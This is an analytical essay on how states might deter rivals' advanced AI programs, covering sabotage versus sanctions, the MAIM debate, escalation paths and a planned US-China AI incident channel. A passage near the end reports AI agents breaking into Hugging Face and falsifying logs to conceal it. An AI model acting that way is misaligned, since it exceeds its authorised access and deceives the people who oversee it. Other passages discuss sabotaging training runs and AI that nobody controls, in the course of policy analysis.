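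Fearon sees a danger if AI makes nuclear forces look less secure. Each side might then rush to build new weapons, and in a severe crisis each might fear that the other was about to strike. Mueller objects that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. He recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating AI's future military power. AI companies have reason to exaggerate it, because grand predictions attract investors.

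Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives is the most dangerous part, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous, because racing companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. In the closing-window example, openness helps at any speed, because the threatener learns sooner whether the program is dangerous. If the program moves fast without being open, the threatener has less time to find out and may have to act on a suspicion.

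### When punishment expires

Hardening AI facilities still leaves the target's ports and banks exposed. A state that relies on the threat of punishment therefore has no reason to act before the hardening is finished, and can wait for better evidence.

Punishment may no longer work once the program succeeds. Suppose that sanctions have a 40% chance of forcing the target to halt before then, and none afterward. With K at 40 and D at 150, a threatener at its last opportunity would impose them if it was more than 67% sure that the program was dangerous. The pressure to act comes later than with sabotage, but neither government knows exactly when it will come.

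Punishment also gives the target a reason to race to finish its program before the harm becomes serious. But the target has less reason to strike first, at least where the punishment doesn't depend on a few exposed weapons. Destroying weapons, for example, wouldn't stop another country from cutting off trade.

If Fearon is right that nuclear vulnerability will last, part of the threat will last too. The threatener can then let the program succeed and threaten to retaliate only if the target uses its AI for conquest or coercion. Such a red line would be easy to see and would remove the need to attack on suspicion. But it wouldn't help a threatener whose main fear is an AI that nobody controls, because threats against the country that built it might not deter such an AI.

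### Testing the threat in small steps

A target that doubts the threatener's will to carry out the threat can test it at little risk with salami tactics. Delaney describes how the United States might add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China never sees a moment to intervene.

Defenses on the threatener's own territory work well against small steps, because a soldier who advances a hundred meters still meets a defender. Sabotage and punishment require a new decision at each step. Suppose a program would cause a harm of 80 when complete, and the target builds it in ten equal steps. With q at 0.6 and K at 40, an attack isn't worthwhile until the ninth step. The target can safely take eight steps, stop to harden its program until q is 0.4, and then complete the last two without making an attack worthwhile.

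Punishment is more vulnerable to this tactic. A saboteur that waits can still destroy what the target built in the earlier steps, but a punisher that has let eight steps pass has to make the target dismantle something it already owns, which is compellence. Each unanswered step also suggests that the punisher won't follow through next time. Inaction is weaker evidence about a saboteur, which may be waiting until the program is worth attacking. Freedman observes that once a state has to recover a lost position, its opponent becomes the one doing the deterring. For example, a country that has finished a giant cluster can declare that it will defend the site.

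Delaney thinks deliberate vagueness about what would trigger a response can help deter a rival. No NATO country has published exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before it was shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response at all. Unlike a drone flight, which leaves the border where it was, a new data center stays in place and makes the next step easier, so vagueness may limit how often a state probes a border without stopping a steady buildup.

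A better answer is to match small steps with small penalties. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, proposes agreed safety and security standards with a graded set of responses and a stated trigger for each, including tariffs, restrictions on chips and, in extreme cases, military action. If each tenth of a program is worth 10 to the target, a penalty of 12.5 per step is enough to deter it, as it was for the demand for inspections. Governments would have to draw these red lines quickly, however, and Freedman says red lines work best when states have established them over a long time and tied them to vital interests.

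### The fear of harm after compliance

Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. He thinks coercion often fails because targets expect to suffer even if they comply, and he traces this fear through attempts to end the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The underlying problem, in his view, is an "assurance dilemma" in which anything the coercing state does to make its threats more convincing also makes its promise to hold back less convincing.

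The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this promise from ordinary reassurance, in which a state tries to seem less threatening. A coercer still wants to seem threatening, but only to a target that disobeys.

In the earlier example of two routes to advanced AI, the threat of sabotage made the target prefer a slow, supervised route worth 60 to a fast route with a 52% chance of yielding 100. But if the target thinks the threatener is more than 22% likely to attack the slow route too, with the same 60% chance of destroying it, the fast route becomes the better choice.

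That fear would be reasonable. To threaten sabotage, a government may have to plant malicious software in its rival's data centers in advance, and the software would still be there after the rival complied. The threatener would also still have a motive to attack. If the slow program could eventually do the threatener 70 in harm, an attack with q at 0.6 would prevent an expected harm of 42, slightly more than the 40 that the threatener would lose by attacking.

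When sanctions are costly to the threatener, it saves money by lifting them, so the target can believe that they will end if it complies. The same cost makes the threat to impose them harder to believe. If sabotage would benefit the threatener, the target can easily believe the threat but has little reason to trust a promise not to carry it out. Sanctions lose their advantage when they cost the threatener little, or when some of its industries profit from them.

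| Condition | More stable threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener can protect itself without attacking | Denial | Its defenses keep their value while it waits |
| The target can harden its program within months | Punishment | A saboteur would have to hurry |
| Hardening is slow and the threatener can see what the program is doing | Either | Both kinds of threat can wait for evidence |
| The target would still be open to retaliation after it succeeded | Punishment | The threatener can wait to see how the target uses its AI |
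| Success would make the target invulnerable | Neither | Both threats expire when the program succeeds |
| The target advances in small steps | Denial by defense | Sabotage and punishment need a new decision each time |

### Promises of restraint

A leading country could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack by promising never to use AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest, treats this as one option worth weighing against others, and argues that such a promise would benefit the United States because a preventive war would do great harm even to the winner.

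Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to a credible American promise. The promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger, so a penalty that looks large today may be trivial by then. American intentions may also change, because the country elects new leaders or because power changes the ones it has. Public promises are especially weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it, and because an aggressive government could make the same promise and wait until it was stronger.

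Another proposal is to make the abuse of power difficult or impossible through steps called foreclosure guarantees. Possible measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models, using hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and changing the government's internal procedures and war powers. More speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically. Rivals would have to be able to verify any of these measures, and a rule written into software is easier to remove than a restriction built into a chip.

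The task is easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose that China would suffer a harm of 400 if the United States used superintelligence against it, and that an attack on the American program has a q of 0.6 and a K of 40. If China is certain that the United States will gain this power, it holds back only if it puts the chance of abuse below 17%. Now suppose it sees only a 50% chance that such power is possible and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so. It then holds back if it puts the chance of abuse below 67%. In that case, the United States needs to seem only somewhat less menacing, even if China still doesn't trust it.

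A pledge to respect China's sovereignty would not reassure a Chinese government that fears the United States will lose control of its AI. That government would want to know how American laboratories test and supervise their models.

Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs and could cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI worldwide and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most weight on resilience because he doubts that the two governments trust each other enough for promises alone to work. In the closing-window example, a program that is already resilient offers an attacker no fleeting opportunity, so the danger comes while the country is still building that resilience.

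Other parts of the plan conflict with each other. Spies who learn that a rival is behaving well also learn where its important sites are. A country that invests to avoid falling behind can look from outside exactly like one racing to win, and the United States already believes it is ahead. Mazarr presents the plan as tentative. It would need some limit on the investment, or at least some way to explain it, before it could reassure Chinese leaders.

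### Making programs easier to read

Better information would ease both the closing window and the assurance problem, but inspections are hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also see commercial and military secrets, whereas international inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's army.

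One proposal is for governments and companies to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Leading states and firms would form a cartel with common standards, such as separate hardware and networks for military systems or technical markings that civilian models lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. The proposal cites American and Soviet rockets as a precedent. Missiles and space launchers were at first deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but both countries later put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launching satellites from the surface. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made these choices for arms control.

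This would calm fears about AI-guided missiles more than fears about superintelligence. A company could train a superintelligence on commercial hardware for ordinary customers, and the system might be dangerous however the cartel had labeled it. Brundage's suggestion fits that case better. He wants countries and companies to account for how they use their computing power, until the unexplained remainder is too small to matter. If a rival accounted for most of its chips, a threatener could wait longer before attacking, and the rival would have better grounds to expect no attack.

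## How each threat escalates once it is carried out

If the target goes ahead and the threatener acts, deterrence has failed and the two governments are in a conflict. Denial usually begins as a secret attack on the program and gets more violent if that doesn't work. Punishment is public from the start and spreads to more industries and countries while the target's training runs continue.

### From a corrupted training run to a missile strike

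Suppose Chinese hackers secretly corrupt an American training run. If nobody notices, nobody will retaliate. The risk of escalation begins when the operation fails or the developer finds the malicious code. The developer goes back to a saved version of the model, searches its network and closes the route the hackers used. This sets it back a few weeks and cuts off access that may have taken China months to get.

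The American government might say little in public at this stage, because nobody has died and officials may not be sure who was responsible. It could still retaliate in secret, and the target might not be Chinese AI. After Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, hackers linked to Iran jammed the websites of dozens of American banks and, in 2012, wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many analysts see those attacks as partly a response to Stuxnet and other cyberattacks on Iran, although neither the banks nor Aramco had anything to do with the nuclear program.

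If China still wants to stop the American program, its next option is an open cyberattack on the data center or the power plant that supplies it. Nearby residents may lose electricity too, and Washington can no longer act as if nothing had happened. Malicious software can also spread further than its makers intended. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukrainian businesses, and it disabled computers at companies around the world. As Drexel recounts in *Promethean Rivalry*, it eventually hit Russia too.

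AI may make this stage harder to control. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS study, warns that AI could make cyberattacks more useful militarily while weakening people's ability to de-escalate. If AI agents attack and respond within minutes, officials may learn of an exchange only after it is over. The study also argues that unreliable AI favors attackers who don't mind collateral damage, because they lose less than defenders when something goes wrong.

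If the cyberattack fails as well, the threatener must either stop or use missiles or saboteurs on the ground. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threatener could face this choice early. Cyberattacks have rarely had much impact, they note, even in wars involving countries that are good at them. A leading developer could also set large numbers of AI agents to fixing its software. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government might fire at a data center, wrongly believing that its rival was training its most advanced model there, perhaps because the rival had begun hiding its work.

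A strike on a data center in China or the United States would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. It would probably kill people, and the victim would usually know who had fired. The victim could retaliate in kind by destroying the attacker's data centers, but only if the attacker had some worth destroying. If Russia hit an American data center, the United States would have little Russian AI to target and might strike a military base or a power plant instead. A conflict with a country that has a weak AI program would therefore spread beyond AI sooner than a conflict with a country that has a strong one.

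A victim that retaliates elsewhere can choose a weak point. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game about a Taiwan crisis in which each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets of cyberattack. Five were ordinary transport targets, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI and data, including sensor readings and shipment-planning software. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team spread its defenses across both groups, while the Chinese team concentrated its attack on West Coast ports. The game is weak evidence of how often real attackers would do this, because its rules rewarded concentration, and it didn't test attacks on AI training. But it illustrates why protecting a few AI sites wouldn't protect a country from retaliation.

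The threatener can stop at any of these stages. In the earlier model, it should stop once another attack would do the threatener more harm than the attack could be expected to prevent. But a government that has attacked openly and failed looks weak if it stops, so its leaders may see that embarrassment as a reason to launch a more severe attack.

### What secrecy costs the threatener

Covert sabotage puts less pressure on the target to retaliate, because voters don't know about it and officials may doubt who did it. But that doubt also makes officials less likely to recognize the sabotage as a warning and be deterred from continuing.

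Suppose an American developer thinks there is a 30% chance that China is sabotaging its training runs. Runs fail 20% of the time on their own and 60% of the time under sabotage. When a run fails, the developer should raise its estimate to 56%. A failure is weaker evidence when the sabotage is subtler. If sabotage raises the failure rate only to 30%, the same failure should raise the estimate only to 39%.

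The threatener could solve this by privately telling the target's government what it has done. But the admission would remove the doubt that protected the threatener, and it might help the target find the malicious code. The target could also publish the admission.

A dispute about MAIM centers on how much this matters. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features they think made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim can very likely still retaliate, and its retaliation will very likely succeed. Governments are unlikely to lose control of their nuclear weapons, and both sides understand the whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney find each feature missing or doubtful in the case of AI. Attacks may become especially hard to attribute, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and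 methods, or attack without a clear operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on preemption. Under MAIM, states disable a project because they fear what it will produce, and a ruined training run is useless no matter who ruined it.

They are right about a single act of sabotage, which can stop a project even if it is anonymous. But they also want states to take increasingly severe steps that "communicate rising discomfort" and show a readiness to go further. This works only if the target knows who is responsible, and it won't if it blames the attack on faulty hardware or the wrong country. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case for MAIM, says that a rival's destabilizing project must "provoke retaliation". That may be loose wording, since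 nobody has attacked anything at that point, but a target that is supposed to fear retaliation needs to know who would retaliate.

Under MAIM, the target can also threaten retaliation to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, while hardening its program and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM. Attribution would then matter a great deal, because if Washington were 80% sure that China was responsible and retaliated, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was attacking the wrong country. A third country that wanted the two to fight would have a reason to forge the evidence.

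### Punishment while the program keeps running

If the threatener begins with sanctions, the target knows at once who imposed them and why, because the threatener has to announce its terms. Exporters and banks in both countries, and companies elsewhere that trade with them, start to lose money, while the target's AI researchers keep working. The target can respond with its own sanctions, so it has less need to use force.

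A dispute over chips in November 2026 showed how a conflict over AI can spread to other industries. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls are a form of denial, but China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, which could have included restricting mineral exports. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire later that month.

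The two presidents still met on friendly terms on November 19, and both said they wanted stable relations. They had time to meet because nobody had died and either government could still reverse what it had done. Leaders would have far less room to negotiate in the days after a missile strike.

That extra time is useful only if one side gives way before the program succeeds. Suppose sanctions have been in place for a year and the target has found other suppliers. The threatener has borne a year of economic losses, and the program is a year closer to completion. The threatener can now blockade ports or bomb bases, which could start the war that sanctions were meant to avoid, or it can attack the program itself, which the target has had a year to harden.

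Starting with an attack on an unrelated asset, such as a port, would be worse than starting with a strike on a data center. Either would immediately kill people and invite retaliation, but bombing the port would delay the program only if the target's leaders decided to halt it.

### When a delay is not enough

Denial may only partly work. If sabotage delays the program but the target resumes work, the threatener has to repeat the attack, launch a bigger one, punish the target or give up. MIRI expects the threatener to end up relying on punishment.

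To test that prediction, suppose a permanent halt to the target's program would be worth 100 to the threatener and each year of delay would be worth 15. One covert operation has already succeeded, and the target has since improved its security, so a repeat would delay the program by only three months.

| Option | Expected benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the covert sabotage | 3.75 (three months' delay) | 5 | −1.25 |
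| Strike data centers and chip factories | 30 (two years' delay) | 60 | −30 |
| Punish the target | 20 (a 20% chance of a halt) | 15 | 5 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, MIRI is right and the threatener should turn to punishment. But if punishment had only a 10% chance of forcing a halt, the threatener would gain 10 and lose 15 by punishing, so it should give up. If each year of delay were worth 40, perhaps because the threatener needed two more years to catch up, it would gain 80 and lose 60 from the strikes, so its best choice would be to keep attacking the program.

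MIRI's conclusion therefore holds only if a delay is worth little to the threatener and the target is fairly sensitive to punishment. The target's behavior is some evidence against the second condition, since a government that continues its program after losing a training run probably wants it badly and may also tolerate sanctions. The tabletop exercises described earlier support MIRI's claim about delay better than its claim about what happens afterward.

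Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly, and the United States and its allies tightened sanctions over the next two years. Iran accepted limits in 2015, the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The attackers thus moved from denial through sabotage to punishment through sanctions and then a bargain, but returned to denial with much heavier weapons when the bargain collapsed and punishment failed. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear work, and within six months the United States and Iran were at war.

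Widening a denial campaign also makes it more punitive, whatever the threatener intends. A single strike might hit one training site, but to keep a dispersed program from recovering, the threatener has to hit dozens, many of which also host payroll systems or hospital records. The people who depend on those services will experience the attack as punishment, and their government will be under pressure to respond to it as punishment.

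### Whether a race would be safer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, so the dangers of these threats are not enough reason for the great powers to race instead. AI could help a country find its rival's missile submarines and warheads. Nuclear powers that feared this would keep their forces closer to launch and react to weaker signs of attack. Swarms of autonomous drones could do serious damage without crossing any recognized nuclear red line. Militaries that rely on AI advice may also decide so quickly that leaders have no time to use a hotline. Two governments trying to finish first have less time to negotiate about these risks.

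One weakness of deterrence is that everyone able to start a war has to understand the arrangement. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy complained that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word", a phrase Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow to describe this problem. They take no position on whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear escalation.

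The total risk of nuclear war depends heavily on how long a race or a standoff lasts. Suppose a race carries a 1% chance of nuclear war each month and ends after three years, for a total risk of about 30%. A standoff with half the monthly risk is safer only if it lasts less than about six years. After eight years, its total risk would be 38%. Deterrence therefore has to lead to something better, such as inspections or a negotiated slowdown. This comparison somewhat understates the case for deterrence, though, because it assumes that the danger ends when somebody wins the race. The danger continues if nobody can control the winning AI, or if the loser is afraid and still has nuclear weapons.

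Jacob Stokes, a China specialist who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wants American officials to think through such choices in advance. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he describes four phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. He recommends an exercise in which officials work through when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. After the report came out, he said agencies including the Defense Department should work out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening.

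Preparing to steal the technology gives a government an option short of war if it fails to stop its rival. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. A government that accepted this would have less reason to use force in the second phase. But he warns that the phases may blur together, and officials might then not know which decision they faced. An exercise could help them notice that problem early, but if China heard about the exercise, Chinese officials might see it as planning for an attack.

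### What could keep a conflict small

Putting data centers in remote places, as Delaney suggests, would give the victim's government more freedom in how it responds, because a strike might kill nobody. Customers could still lose services, though, unless companies separated frontier training from commercial work. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialized AI infrastructure as one thing countries could agree on to support MAIM.

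Separation would protect commercial sites only if attackers believed it would last. An attacker that expected the target government to seize commercial chips for its leading lab would have a reason to hit the commercial sites too. To protect them, the target would have to make it hard to move those chips to frontier training, for example by keeping them in small clusters with slow connections between them. The target would then lose a useful reserve of chips, and companies would lose the freedom to use the same chips to train models and serve customers.

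U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such a rule would prohibit automatic missile retaliation for an attack on a data center, which a government might otherwise use to make its threats believable. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments also still have to define a major operation, and it is unclear whether a cyberattack on a training run would count.

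The most relevant project is a communication channel for AI incidents, which the U.S. and Chinese governments announced at the end of a Washington summit in September 2026. The White House calls the talks behind it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

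The planned US-China AI incident channel could prevent a war that neither government wanted. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese AI company, Beijing might well take it for sabotage, and a prompt call from Washington could correct the mistake. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he thinks this kind of unauthorized access is a likely trigger for an alert. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

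The channel would do much less about deliberate sabotage. A government that had secretly corrupted its rival's training run would use the channel to deny it, as would an innocent government. The victim might not call, since asking about a failed run would reveal that its program was behind schedule. The channel could still help after an open attack, when the attacker wants to explain that it has hit one site and will stop there. Whether the victim believes this depends on what has happened before, which is a reason to have officials who already know each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for developing "a habit of talking" before anything goes wrong.

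In November 2026 the two governments were still planning the channel. Bessent said on November 10 that it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The next round of talks was set for November 27 (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

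UDN, a Taiwanese news site, also reports that officials have been preparing the dialogue within the framework the two countries use for trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round. Under this arrangement, a fight over tariffs or minerals during the punishment sequence might interrupt the trade talks and also delay the incident channel.
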